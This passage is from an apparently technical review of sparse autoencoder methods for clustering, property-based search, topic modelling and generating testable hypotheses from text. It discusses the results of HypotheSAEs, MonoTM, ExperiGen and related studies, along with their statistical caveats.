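| Instruction-tuned embedding | Time and duration | 52% | −15.0 |
| Instruction-tuned embedding | Money | 98% | −40.1 |
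| Instruction-tuned embedding | Counting objects | 88% | −21.6 |
| SAE | Words such as "First" and "Then" | 75% | −2.4 |
| SAE | Connectors such as "so" and "since" | 55% | −4.2 |
| SAE | Direct solutions | 73% | −4.3 |

The SAE clusters group the solutions by how they are written, and the z-scores confirm that the dense embeddings hardly reflect this grouping. The instruction-tuned embedding grouped the solutions by content, although the request mentioned reasoning style. But the SAE clusters are less accurate on average (68% versus 78% for the dense embedding). Two of the three descriptions also refer to particular words, so the clusters may reflect phrasing more than reasoning, a common problem with features that seem to represent reasoning.

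Both alternatives in this comparison were embeddings. A language model could also read a sample of the solutions, identify different ways of reasoning and sort the rest accordingly. This would be the natural alternative for a collection of only 1,000 short texts.

### How the phrase shapes the groups

The results depend on whether the SAE has suitable features and whether the user's phrase resembles their labels. Jiang and colleagues clustered film descriptions by how the characters are described. Some of the groups made sense, such as stories about an unlikely pair, but accuracy ranged from 17% to 71%. The lowest score, for "a group of people uniting for a common purpose", was below the 20% expected from random guessing among five clusters. The most central film in this cluster was about strangers in Los Angeles whose lives collide. The instruction-tuned embedding grouped the films mainly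 by genre, with accuracies from 34% to 87%. Its clusters were clearer but did not reflect the requested property.

Without a filter, the SAE grouped the film descriptions by how they were written, such as whether they began by naming the main character or by setting the scene. So SAE embeddings, too, may group texts by a property other than the one the user wants. On larger and more varied collections, unfiltered SAE clusters were about as accurate as dense ones overall, but their scores varied more. Among 50 clusters of chatbot responses, one about capital cities scored 100% and one about code snippets scored 0.5%.

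SAE training does not require similar texts to have similar features. Jaccard similarity also gives every feature the same weight. If a dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate kinds of sadness rather than sadness from surprise. Jiang and colleagues tried to recover human labels for the sentiment and emotion of tweets, and found no combination of phrases and number of features that worked. General-purpose embeddings also failed, although models fine-tuned for these tasks do well.

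Spectral clustering also returns as many groups as the user requests, even if the texts do not fall into groups. A simple check is to reword the phrase, change the number of features and see whether the same texts stay together. Groups that disappear after a small change probably don't reflect a clear division in the data.

### Searching for a property

The same filtering works for search. Property-based retrieval looks for texts that have a certain quality, such as flattery or a change of language, even if that quality is never stated in them, while a typical search engine looks for texts that are about a subject or answer a question.

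Jiang and colleagues find the features whose labels are closest to the query, then use a language model to remove irrelevant features and rank the rest by relevance. They score each document by a weighted sum of the features' strengths in it, giving higher-ranked features more weight. Relying almost entirely on the top feature gave poor results, because single labels are often too narrow or imprecise.

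They tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each collection, and used a language model to judge which texts matched. In the strongest alternative they tried, a language model first wrote phrases that might appear in a matching text. An OpenAI embedding model then ranked the texts by similarity to each phrase, and they merged the rankings.

The table shows the mean average precision. The score for one query is the average of the precision at each relevant text, meaning the share of results up to and including that text that are relevant. If the only two relevant texts rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The last column shows the scores when the rankings from both methods are merged.

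| Collection | Embedding with phrases | SAE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The Pile (mixed texts) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Short stories | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The SAE did clearly better than the embedding method on three collections, about the same on two and worse on prompts. Merging the two methods' rankings gave the best result on every collection except reasoning traces, so the methods seem to find different texts. Adding the SAE to the embedding method raised the average score by 0.08, compared with 0.02 for replacing the embedding method with the SAE.

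One query was for responses that were repetitive or stuck in a loop. The plain OpenAI embedding returned texts about this kind of problem, including one explaining that a model's context memory was becoming corrupted. The SAE returned texts that were actually stuck, such as a French passage that kept repeating "de la peur" and a recipe that listed the same ingredients repeatedly. The SAE had several features for this, including one labeled "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop". The SAE scored 0.53 on this query, compared with 0.13 for the embedding with phrases.

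An SAE can make the same mistake in reverse. For a query about brief responses, the top feature was labeled as instructions requesting brief responses, and the SAE scored 0.43 compared with 0.66 for the embedding with phrases. The SAE also did much worse at finding prompts that ask for a story (0.11 compared with 0.72) and texts in the Pile with questions about programming (0.20 compared with 0.76). It did better at finding prompts that mix languages (0.81 compared with 0.24) or contain emojis (0.48 compared with 0.07). It is worth reading a few texts that activate the chosen features before searching a whole collection.

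For ordinary search, SAE features offer less of an advantage. *Latent Terms* trains SAEs on models built for search and treats each feature as a word, so no one has to choose or label features. It ranks documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to words that are frequent in a document but rare in the collection. Across 15 collections, the average score was 0.526 with one model's SAE features and 0.521 with its dense embeddings. More than half of the SAE's features represented broad topics, and about a third represented particular words. Comparing texts by all of these features would therefore still depend largely on subject.

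### Clusters and topics

Clustering puts each text in one group, but a complaint can be about both a late delivery and a rude driver. Topic models allow for this by describing each document as a mixture of topics. In the classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a list of words with probabilities. In a topic about delivery, "parcel", "late" and "courier" might have high probabilities.

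An SAE works as a clustering method only when it assigns one feature to each text, as a TopK SAE does with k = 1. Each feature then defines a cluster. This can work well on artificial points in a plane, if the SAE receives each point's closeness to 100 reference points instead of its coordinates. When the points form five round clumps and the SAE has five features, each clump usually gets its own feature. On a grid of 18 clumps, the SAE fails to distinguish several of them. The number of features also has to be right. In the five-clump case, the correct number can be identified because adding features beyond the fifth barely reduces the reconstruction error. Harder arrangements show no such leveling off.

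With a larger k, several features describe each text, much as several topics do in a topic model. Girrbach and Akata (2026) formalize this resemblance in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*. LDA treats each word in a document as the result of two steps, picking a topic from the document's mixture and then picking a word from that topic. Girrbach and Akata model an embedding in the same way, except that the second step adds a small vector in the topic's direction instead of picking a word. If there are many small contributions and each topic has a fixed direction, the embedding x is roughly Wa, where each column of W is a topic's direction and a lists the total strength of each topic in the document.

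The next question is which strengths are most probable for a given embedding. Suppose that the part of x that the topics do not explain is Gaussian noise with variance σ², that the total strength follows an exponential distribution with rate β, and that all mixtures of topics are equally likely beforehand. The most probable a is then the one that minimises

‖x − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β‖a‖₁

where no strength can be negative. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, with λ = 2σ²β. The squared error comes from the assumption about noise, and the penalty comes from the assumption that large total strengths are unlikely. Girrbach and Akata give a similar derivation for TopK.

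Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are better understood as themes than as controls for steering a model. The derivation does not establish this, because it does not require a direction to represent a theme. A direction for sarcasm or long documents would fit equally well, and Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings also contain information about sentiment, length and style. The derivation also does not show what happens when someone changes a feature inside a language model.

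### Turning features into topics

To get ordinary topics from an SAE, Girrbach and Akata first learn a list of word probabilities for each feature, so that the active features together predict the words in a document. They reserve 30% of the prediction for words that are common across documents. They then merge features with similar words until they have the desired number of topics, which they can change later without retraining the SAE.

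The SAE's topics were compared with those of eight neural topic models on five collections of reviews, news and social media posts. In one test, a language model was given five words from one topic and one word from another, and had to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the language model was right 54% of the time for the SAE's topics and 45% for those of the best alternative. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. The SAE ranked second for how much its topics differed from one another. Merging features with similar words may help the SAE in the intruder test, since the test favours topics whose words belong together.

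In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) trained SAEs on dense embeddings of each collection, then ran ordinary LDA with active features in place of words and feature strengths in place of word counts. They used a different test, matching each topic to a category that people had assigned to the documents and calculating F1 scores. The table shows micro F1, which gives most weight to large categories, followed by macro F1, which gives every category the same weight.

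| Collection | Documents | Categories | LDA on words | Best neural topic model | LDA on SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 18,846 | 20 | 0.37, 0.35 | 0.58, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Web of Science (abstracts) | 46,985 | 7 | 0.51, 0.47 | 0.55, 0.52 | 0.58, 0.54 |
| Reuters (news) | 12,561 | 47 | 0.34, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.17 | 0.32, 0.21 |

SAE features gave a large improvement on 20 Newsgroups and a small one on Web of Science. On Reuters, LDA on words had the best micro F1, and the difference in macro F1 was tiny. The SAE scores are averages over 12 settings that Joh and Yu chose from a range that had worked well on these same collections, which gives the SAE features some advantage.

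Both pairs of researchers left out BERTopic, a popular method that clusters dense embeddings, because it assigns each document to one topic instead of a mixture. But each document in 20 Newsgroups and Web of Science has only one category, and Joh and Yu scored only the most probable topic for each document. Clustering the embeddings directly would therefore have been a fair comparison on these two collections, and would have shown whether the improvement came from the SAE or the embeddings.

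Joh and Yu also found that the settings that gave the best topics did not give the clearest features. On 20 Newsgroups, using a dictionary of 2,048 features, they raised the number of features active in each document from 8 to 32. Micro F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.66, but the share of features with a label fidelity of at least 0.8 fell from 35% to 14%. Removing the poorly labelled features generally made the topics worse.

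Joh and Yu's method, MonoTM, therefore estimates topics and describes them in separate steps. It first estimates each document's mixture of topics from all the features of one SAE. It then keeps these mixtures fixed and describes the topics using only well-labelled features, which can come from a second SAE with fewer active features per document. One topic matched a newsgroup for miscellaneous politics. Descriptions based on words led to the name "Gun rights", while MonoTM's led to "American culture wars", which also covers the newsgroup's posts about sexuality and morality. For a topic about crude oil, a language model that read sample documents suggested "Ecuador oil crisis", while MonoTM gave "OPEC oil market". These are individual examples, and Joh and Yu did not score the names.

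Leaving out poorly labelled features can hide properties other than subject. Joh and Yu examined the omitted features most strongly associated with topics. In the Reuters collection, about 71% of them had labels that mentioned format, register or numbers. Omitting them does little harm when describing what the news is about. But grouping the same stories by register would require these features, and targeted clustering can select them only if their labels are accurate.

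## Generating hypotheses about what predicts an outcome

Researchers often want to explain an outcome associated with each text, called the target variable, such as the clicks a headline received, the stars a reviewer gave or the party a speaker belongs to. A model trained on dense embeddings can often predict this outcome, but the embeddings don't show which properties of the texts matter. Counting words and phrases gives a readable list, but researchers then have to interpret it. Movva and colleagues developed HypotheSAEs to produce hypotheses in plain words, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

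### The procedure

1. Train a small SAE on dense embeddings of the texts. This step ignores the target variable.
2. Use a regression to select the features that best predict the target, usually 20 of them.
3. Have a language model label each selected feature. Each label is a hypothesis.
4. Have a cheaper language model decide whether each label applies to each of a set of held-out texts, which played no part in the earlier steps. Then test whether its answers predict the target.

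The regression in step 2 is a lasso, which chooses a weight β for each feature to minimise

(1/N) × ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here y lists the outcomes of the N texts, and Z has one row per text and one column per feature. As in an SAE's loss, a higher λ leaves fewer non-zero entries, so the program adjusts λ until exactly 20 features have non-zero weight. For yes-or-no outcomes, a logistic version selects features in the same way.

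The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that randomly assigned readers to different headlines for the same article. For each experiment, Movva and colleagues took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates and tried to predict which was which. Their one change to the method for this dataset was to subtract one headline's feature strengths from the other's, so a feature could help only if the two headlines differed in it.

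### From a feature to a sentence

The regression selects features, and researchers want to test the sentences that label them. If a label describes its feature poorly, the feature may predict clicks while the label does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit, which they call a triangle inequality, on how much predictive power is lost this way.

The separation of a feature is the difference between the average outcome of the texts on which it is active and the average outcome of the rest. A label has a separation too, between the texts it applies to and the rest. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the two separations differ by at most

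δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / p

where p is the share of texts on which the feature is inactive or the share to which the label does not apply, whichever is lower.

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000 texts and its label applies to 100, and 95 texts are in both groups. Precision and recall are both 0.95 and p is 0.9, so δ is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. If the feature has a separation of 0.20, the label must have a separation of at least about 0.14.

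The limit holds because each group of 100 has only five texts that the other lacks. In the worst case, the five texts that the label misses all have an outcome of 1, and the five that it wrongly includes all have an outcome of 0. The labelled group's average is then 5/100 = 0.05 lower than the active group's. The same swap raises the average of the other 900 texts by 5/900, or about 0.006, so the separation falls by about 0.056 in total.

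The guarantee is weak for labels of ordinary quality. Labels in the main experiments had an average F1 of 0.84. At that score, the lower of a label's precision and recall is at most 0.84, so with p at 0.9 the possible loss is at least 0.18. For a feature with a separation of 0.20, the guaranteed separation would be at most about 0.02. These F1 scores also come from balanced samples of strongly and weakly active texts, whereas the inequality requires precision and recall over all texts.

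Actual losses were much smaller than the worst case. For restaurant reviews, replacing the 20 features with a language model's answers about their labels reduced the share of variance explained by 6 percentage points. For speeches in Congress, the same replacement caused no loss. The loss for speeches came from keeping only 20 of the 4,096 features, which suggests that the speeches supported more than 20 useful hypotheses.

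### Comparison with other methods

Movva and colleagues first tested HypotheSAEs on collections where they knew the answer. One contained 11,979 Wikipedia articles, and an article's outcome was "yes" if it belonged to any of five topics. The task was to recover those topics. The method's hypotheses matched them with an average F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic. It correctly identified tropical storms and episodes of *The Simpsons*, but described roads in the northeastern United States too narrowly, as New York State routes.

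The main experiments used the Upworthy headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews, and speeches from the 2005–07 Congress. The competing methods were BERTopic and two based on language models, NLParam and HypoGeniC. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, has a language model describe the network's units, and keeps a description only if it improves the predictions. HypoGeniC shows a language model some texts with their outcomes and asks for hypotheses, then asks for new ones based on the texts whose outcomes the first ones predicted incorrectly.

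Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per collection. The table shows how many were statistically significant on held-out texts, followed by how well all 20 together predicted the outcome.

| Method | Headlines (AUC) | Yelp (variance explained) | Congress (AUC) | Total significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (76%) | 15 (0.70) | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (58%) | 8 (0.65) | 24 of 60 |
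| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (65%) | 10 (0.64) | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (78%) | 5 (0.68) | 20 of 60 |

The significance test puts all 20 hypotheses into one regression, so a hypothesis is significant only if it improves the prediction made from the other 19. This favors varied hypotheses, but even a small effect can be significant. Discussing economic growth was a significant predictor of a speaker's party with a separation of only 0.01. Some repetition also remains, as six of the 15 significant hypotheses about Yelp reviews concern bad service or badly behaved staff.

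HypotheSAEs lost one comparison, to HypoGeniC, on how well the hypotheses predicted Yelp ratings. One of HypoGeniC's strongest hypotheses was about disappointment with the overall dining experience, which nearly restates the rating. Some of HypotheSAEs' hypotheses were more informative, such as those about food poisoning and dishonest business practices, but others were about enthusiasm and exclamation marks.

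Movva and colleagues tested how much the SAE contributed by replacing it with other sources of features and keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

| Source of features | Significant hypotheses | Average label F1 | Average prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 of 60 | 0.84 | 0.717 |
| Single dimensions of the embedding | 30 of 60 | 0.55 | 0.706 |
| Units of a network trained to predict the target | 27 of 60 | 0.64 | 0.699 |
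| Principal components | 23 of 60 | 0.55 | 0.697 |

The SAE barely improved prediction. Its advantage was that its features were easier to label and overlapped less, so they produced more distinct hypotheses.

Three computational social scientists from outside the team then rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches without knowing which method had produced them. A majority of the raters found 23 of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs (77%) both helpful and clear. BERTopic came second, with 7 of 11 (64%). These shares are fairly close, so most of the difference in counts comes from HypotheSAEs producing more significant hypotheses.

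For the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, compared with $69.92 and 15 hours for NLParam and $11.02 and almost 10 hours for HypoGeniC. Those two methods use a language model to check every hypothesis against every training text, and Movva and colleagues had to limit them to 20,000 speech excerpts instead of 114,000. An SAE computes the strengths of all the features in one pass over the texts, which takes little compute, and the language model reads only a few hundred texts per selected feature. BERTopic cost $0.19, so it is still a sensible method to try first.

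### What earlier studies had missed

Researchers had already studied both the headlines and the speeches in detail. For the speeches, Gentzkow and colleagues had published a list of 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and adding these raised the AUC to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases.

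The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. The earlier list shows that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, but not whether they praised or criticised them. The corresponding hypothesis is that Democrats criticise oil companies.

Batista and Ross had used a language model to generate five hypotheses about the headlines. Together, these predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. Other studies had found that negative words attract clicks and positive words deter them. The new hypotheses were more specific. Headlines about embarrassing situations or offensive behaviour did better, and those about projects that help a community did worse.

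These comparisons show that the hypotheses contain information missing from particular earlier lists, but not that the ideas would surprise an expert. For example, most political scientists could have guessed without an SAE that Republicans talked more about illegal immigration.

### Testing the hypotheses

Hypotheses look better than they are when judged on the texts they came from, so researchers need to set some texts aside for testing at the start. Movva and colleagues reserved 4,400 of about 14,000 headline pairs.

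A random split is often not enough to keep the held-out texts independent of the training texts. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both sets. They also kept all excerpts from each speech in the same part of the data, and used only one excerpt per speech in the final test.

To correct for running 20 tests, Movva and colleagues lowered the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%. They didn't have to correct for the thousands of features that the regression had rejected, because they hadn't used the held-out texts to select features. This reasoning no longer holds if a researcher looks at the held-out results, changes the size of the SAE and tries again on the same texts.

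The test also depends on the language model that decides whether a label applies. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini et al., 2026) compared such decisions with those of three experts on 1,000 Twitter and Reddit posts, for ten properties ranging from exclamation marks to metaphors. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.79, and the best model, GPT-5-chat, had 0.80. The experts did not fully agree with one another either.

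Random errors mostly hide real effects. When Sengupta and colleagues reversed 20% of the answers in their own system, the number of significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 12 on headlines and from 16 to 10 on fake reviews. Systematic errors can instead create false effects, for example if a language model tends to assume that angry reviewers met rude staff. Movva and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to choose the labels and to test them, so any misreading that affected the choice could also affect the test. To look for such errors, people can check some of the answers separately for texts with high and low outcomes.

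### Prediction and causation

A hypothesis can pass all these tests and still be misleading. In the HypotheSAEs results, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign of a Republican speech, with a separation of 0.30. Sengupta and colleagues argue that the phrase is typical of whichever party has the majority, because its members usually manage the proceedings. In their data, 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When they controlled for the session, the phrase no longer predicted party, and in sessions with a Democratic majority the relationship reversed.

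Holding out some speeches does not solve this problem, because the held-out speeches come from the same sessions. The hypothesis is true of the collection but would fail on speeches from a Congress under Democratic control.

The Upworthy experiment shows whether a headline as a whole affected clicks, but not which of its properties was responsible. Upworthy chose at random which readers saw which headline, so if one headline gets more clicks than another by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. However, editors didn't assign surprise to headlines at random, and a headline that mentions surprise may also be longer or reveal less of the story. To test surprise itself, researchers would need to write pairs of headlines that differ in little else and show them to new readers at random.

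The separation scores come from pairs of the best and worst headlines in each experiment. They record only which headline won, so they don't measure the number of extra clicks either.

Sengupta and colleagues ran a new experiment to test one of their hypotheses, that people are more likely to fill in a web form if it is centred horizontally and has a soft shadow. A large consumer brand sent half its visitors to a page with this design and half to the existing page. The new page produced about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400. This is good evidence that the new design increased sign-ups, but the position and the shadow changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

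### Controlling for what researchers already know

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends HypotheSAEs to let researchers include covariates in the search for hypotheses. Covariates are other known properties of each text, such as its year or subject, and researchers can include one when they suspect it explains a pattern. For example, mentions of national parks predict a politician's party because some states have far more public land than others, even though parks are not a particularly partisan subject.

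Suppose a collection has 100 speeches about procedure, 80 of them by Republicans, and 100 about policy, 20 of them by Republicans. The phrase "unanimous consent" appears in half of each party's procedural speeches and in none of the policy speeches. Republicans gave 80% of the speeches with the phrase and 40% of the rest, a separation of 0.40. But among procedural speeches, Republicans gave 80% of those with the phrase and 80% of those without it, so the phrase doesn't help predict party once the topic is known.

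Xu and colleagues change only the regression that selects features, so they can keep the same SAE. Their main method has two parts:

- Demeaning. From each feature's strength and from the outcome, subtract the average for texts with the same covariate value. In the example, this removes the link between the phrase and party.
- Reweighting. Give texts from small groups more weight, so that each group counts equally. Otherwise, a pattern found only in a small group might have too little influence for the regression to select it.

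This fails if a pattern predicts opposite outcomes in different groups, as with "unanimous consent" under different majorities, because the two effects can cancel out. For such cases, a second method adds a column to the regression for each feature multiplied by the covariate, so that a feature can have a different weight in each group. With 4,096 features and one yes-or-no covariate, the regression grows to 8,193 columns. Many of the added columns are almost all zeros, which makes their weights hard to estimate.

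Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of bills in Congress, which they arranged into pairs of collections with known differences. The table shows the average F1 between the hypotheses and the true differences. In the first two columns, the researchers wanted only differences within certain topics. In the third, every difference reversed after 2011.

| Method | Chosen topics as common as others | Chosen topics rare in one collection | Differences reverse |
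|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Demeaning and reweighting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Extra columns | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, given sample texts and their covariates | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

Each method did best in the situation it was designed for, and adding the extra columns did slightly worse than the ordinary lasso in other situations. So a researcher needs some idea of whether effects are likely to reverse to choose a method. Telling GPT-4.1 about the covariates was not a good substitute for the regression, especially when the relevant texts were rare.

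The evidence from real collections is thinner. Xu and colleagues used speeches in Congress and transcripts of mathematics lessons. For the speeches, the covariate was whether a speech was about policy or procedure. For the lessons, the outcome was how well teachers dealt with students' mistakes, and the covariate was how well they managed behaviour. With the ordinary lasso, teachers' use of language to enforce compliance appeared relevant. With demeaning and reweighting, having students explain concepts to one another in small groups appeared to matter instead.

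Experts rated the helpfulness of the hypotheses that only one method had found, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those from demeaning and reweighting averaged 3.1, and those from the ordinary lasso averaged 2.5. But there were only five hypotheses from each method and two experts for each collection.

These methods can control only for covariates that someone has thought of and measured. They would not have exposed the problem with "unanimous consent" unless a researcher had already suspected that the majority party mattered. Xu and colleagues also stress that controlling for covariates does not make a hypothesis causal.

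### Testing thousands of features at once

Economists often have only a few hundred texts, such as answers to an open-ended survey question. This is too few to train an SAE, and splitting them leaves little data for either generating hypotheses or testing them. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) proposes using a pretrained SAE and testing all its features, without first selecting those that predict an outcome. Carlson argues that selecting features first can discard some that have a real effect and gives researchers another choice they could adjust until they like the results.

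Testing thousands of features can produce many false positives. Suppose that an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 features. At the 5% significance level, about 495 of the other 9,900 will also appear to be affected. Even if the researcher finds all 100 real effects, about 83% of the discoveries will be false.

Dividing the threshold by 10,000 would solve this but would also miss many real effects. Carlson instead limits the chance of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 5 and a limit of 5%, a researcher who makes 17 discoveries can be fairly confident that at least 13 are real.

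To find the cut-off, the procedure simulates experiments in which nothing has an effect. It multiplies each person's deviations from the average on all features by one random number, drawn anew for each person. It then adds up the results for each feature and records the fifth-largest total. It repeats this many times and sets the cut-off at the value that the fifth-largest total exceeds only 5% of the time. If enough features pass, the procedure may lower the cut-off for the rest and test again. Because each person's features share the same random number, features that tend to occur together still do so in the simulations. The cut-off can therefore be less strict than one that has to allow for any possible relationship between features.

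A similar method limits the share of false discoveries. For example, if a researcher makes 162 discoveries with k = 5, at most 4 are likely to be false. The researcher could add the 13 next-strongest features and still keep the share below 10%, because even if all 13 were false, the 175 discoveries would include at most 17 false ones.

Carlson applied the method to four sets of texts from three published studies, using an SAE for one of Google's Gemma models. In each experiment, the original researchers had randomly assigned people to different conditions.

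| Texts | Number of texts | Features tested | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation, after reading an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation, after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Guesses about why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Work emails, written with or without access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

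In the first experiment, some people read that inflation came from demand built up during the pandemic. The original researchers had sorted the answers by hand into 16 kinds of explanation, and found that explanations based on this demand became much more common while those based on energy shortages became less common. Carlson's method also found more talk of demand. It found no drop in features about energy itself, but found fewer references to the war in Ukraine and to other countries. It also found more references to greed and to President Biden, which the 16 categories did not cover.

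In the emails, access to ChatGPT increased people's use of reassuring language and the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", and reduced their use of exclamation marks and informal words.

The evidence for causation is stronger here than in the headline findings, because the researchers randomly assigned the possible cause and the text was the outcome. In the headline data, the possible causes are properties of the text itself, which nobody assigned at random.

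There are fewer distinct findings than discoveries, though. Three of the email features concern the same opening phrase. ChatGPT may also have made many features more common just by making the emails longer. Carlson cut the emails at 1,500 characters, but this does not remove the difference in length if the emails written without ChatGPT were already shorter than that.

Also, the statistical guarantee covers features but not their labels. To check the labels, Carlson set aside 10–20% of the texts and had a language model predict from a feature's label whether the feature was active in each text. The charts of results include only features for which these predictions were more than 75% accurate. A bad label can pass this threshold if the feature is rare. If a feature is active in 10% of texts, a label that fits none of the texts still gives 90% accuracy. Precision and recall, which Carlson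 also describes, would reveal such a label.

The guarantee is approximate, and it requires a small k and enough texts. Carlson's simulations supported it in all but the smallest samples, so some caution is needed about the 138 emails. Researchers can check their own data by randomly assigning people to imaginary groups and running the whole procedure. Any discoveries are then false, so k is too large if the procedure often makes k or more of them.

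### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

Language models can now do much of this work without an SAE. ExperiGen, a system by Sengupta and colleagues, uses two agents. One looks at a summary of the data and a few sample texts, then proposes a hypothesis. The other decides what to measure, has a language model label the texts, writes code for a statistical test and reports the result. The first agent uses the result to revise the hypothesis, for example by controlling for a possible confounder, and later proposes a new one. This is how ExperiGen rejected the hypothesis about "unanimous consent".

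The table shows how accurately each method's hypotheses predicted outcomes, in per cent. The last column is for GPT-4o without any hypotheses or examples.

| Task | Training texts | ExperiGen | HypoGeniC | HypotheSAEs | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Under 1,000 | 78 | 76 | 63 | 65 |
| Headline clicks | Under 1,000 | 70 | 63 | 62 | 68 |
| Persuasive replies on Reddit | 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 59 | 65 |
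| Party of speakers in Congress | 40,000 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 74 |

HypotheSAEs did worse than GPT-4o alone on eight of the ten tasks in the full comparison. Most of these tasks had few texts, which puts an SAE trained from scratch at a disadvantage. On the speeches, the largest collection, HypotheSAEs slightly outperformed HypoGeniC but was 5 points behind ExperiGen.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hypotheses. In one of the two ways of making predictions, GPT-4o received each text along with the hypotheses, so its accuracy depended partly on what it had learned in training. But ExperiGen also found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as the other methods. When data scientists reviewed the hypotheses, they rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's and 20–25% of those from the earlier methods.

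Five professors also reviewed 25 of ExperiGen's hypotheses about persuasion on Reddit. They rated 88% as novel and 76% as worth pursuing (the paper's abstract gives 70%). They did not review hypotheses from any other method, so these ratings can't show that ExperiGen's were better.

An agent can also test ideas that an SAE cannot represent. ExperiGen found that early replies to a Reddit post changed the author's mind 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later ones. An SAE's features of a reply's text cannot represent this pattern because the text doesn't contain the number of replies that came before it.

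The testing agent can make mistakes. When Sengupta and colleagues gave it 20 published findings to check, it correctly confirmed 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones with Qwen3-32B, the model they normally used. With OpenAI's o3, it confirmed 90% and 70%. Trying many ideas also creates false positives. ExperiGen corrects for the number of times it revises a single idea, but not for the number of ideas it tries. If it tried 30 unrelated ideas with no real effect, one or two would pass on average, so ideas that pass still need a test on new data.

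More recent work doesn't settle how agents compare with SAEs. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests an agent called HypAgent against eight alternatives, including the coding agent Claude Code, but none of the eight uses an SAE.

The two approaches miss different things. ExperiGen's first agent receives five randomly chosen texts at a time, so it may miss a rare pattern that its general knowledge does not suggest. An SAE processes every text, but the regression that follows cannot detect a confounder that nobody has measured. With a large collection, a researcher could use an SAE to find candidate hypotheses and then have an agent look for other explanations for each one.

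## Finding what training data may teach a model

Training data often contains patterns that nobody put there on purpose. If most answers to one kind of question include the same phrase, a model trained on them may learn to repeat it. Researchers can use an SAE to search the data for such patterns, but they have to test the trained model to show that it learned them. To show that removing a pattern would change the model, they have to alter the data or the training method and train again.

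### Features that occur together

HypotheSAEs needs a target variable, such as clicks. Jiang and colleagues instead look for any two features that appear in the same texts more often than chance would explain. They measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = ln[p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B))] / −ln p(A and B)

Here p(A) is the share of texts in which feature A is active, and p(A and B) is the share in which features A and B are both active. NPMI is 0 if the features are unrelated, 1 if they only ever appear together and −1 if they never appear together.

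Suppose that in 10,000 texts, a feature for Croatian is active in 200 (0.02), a feature for emojis in 100 (0.01), and both in 80 (0.008). If the features were unrelated, both would be active in about two texts. The numerator of the formula is ln(0.008/0.0002) = ln 40, or about 3.69. The denominator is −ln 0.008, or about 4.83, so the NPMI is about 0.76.

NPMI accounts for how common each feature is, unlike simpler measures such as the share of emoji texts that are in Croatian, which is 80%. A feature active in 80% of all texts would also be active in 80% of the texts with any unrelated feature, but the NPMI of the two would be 0. NPMI can be misleading for rare features, because two features that are both active in the same single text and nowhere else get the maximum score of 1.

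Most pairs with a high NPMI are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar dense embeddings. They also leave out features for grammar and formatting. Pairs that are mostly active on the same or neighbouring tokens are excluded too, because both features may be responding to the same thing. The filters need to be strict because 61,521 labelled features form about 1.9 billion pairs.

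To test the method, the researchers planted artificial texts in a sample of the Pile. Some were Croatian texts full of emojis, some discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and some gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The SAE method found pairs of features matching all three combinations, even when the planted texts made up 1% or less of the collection.

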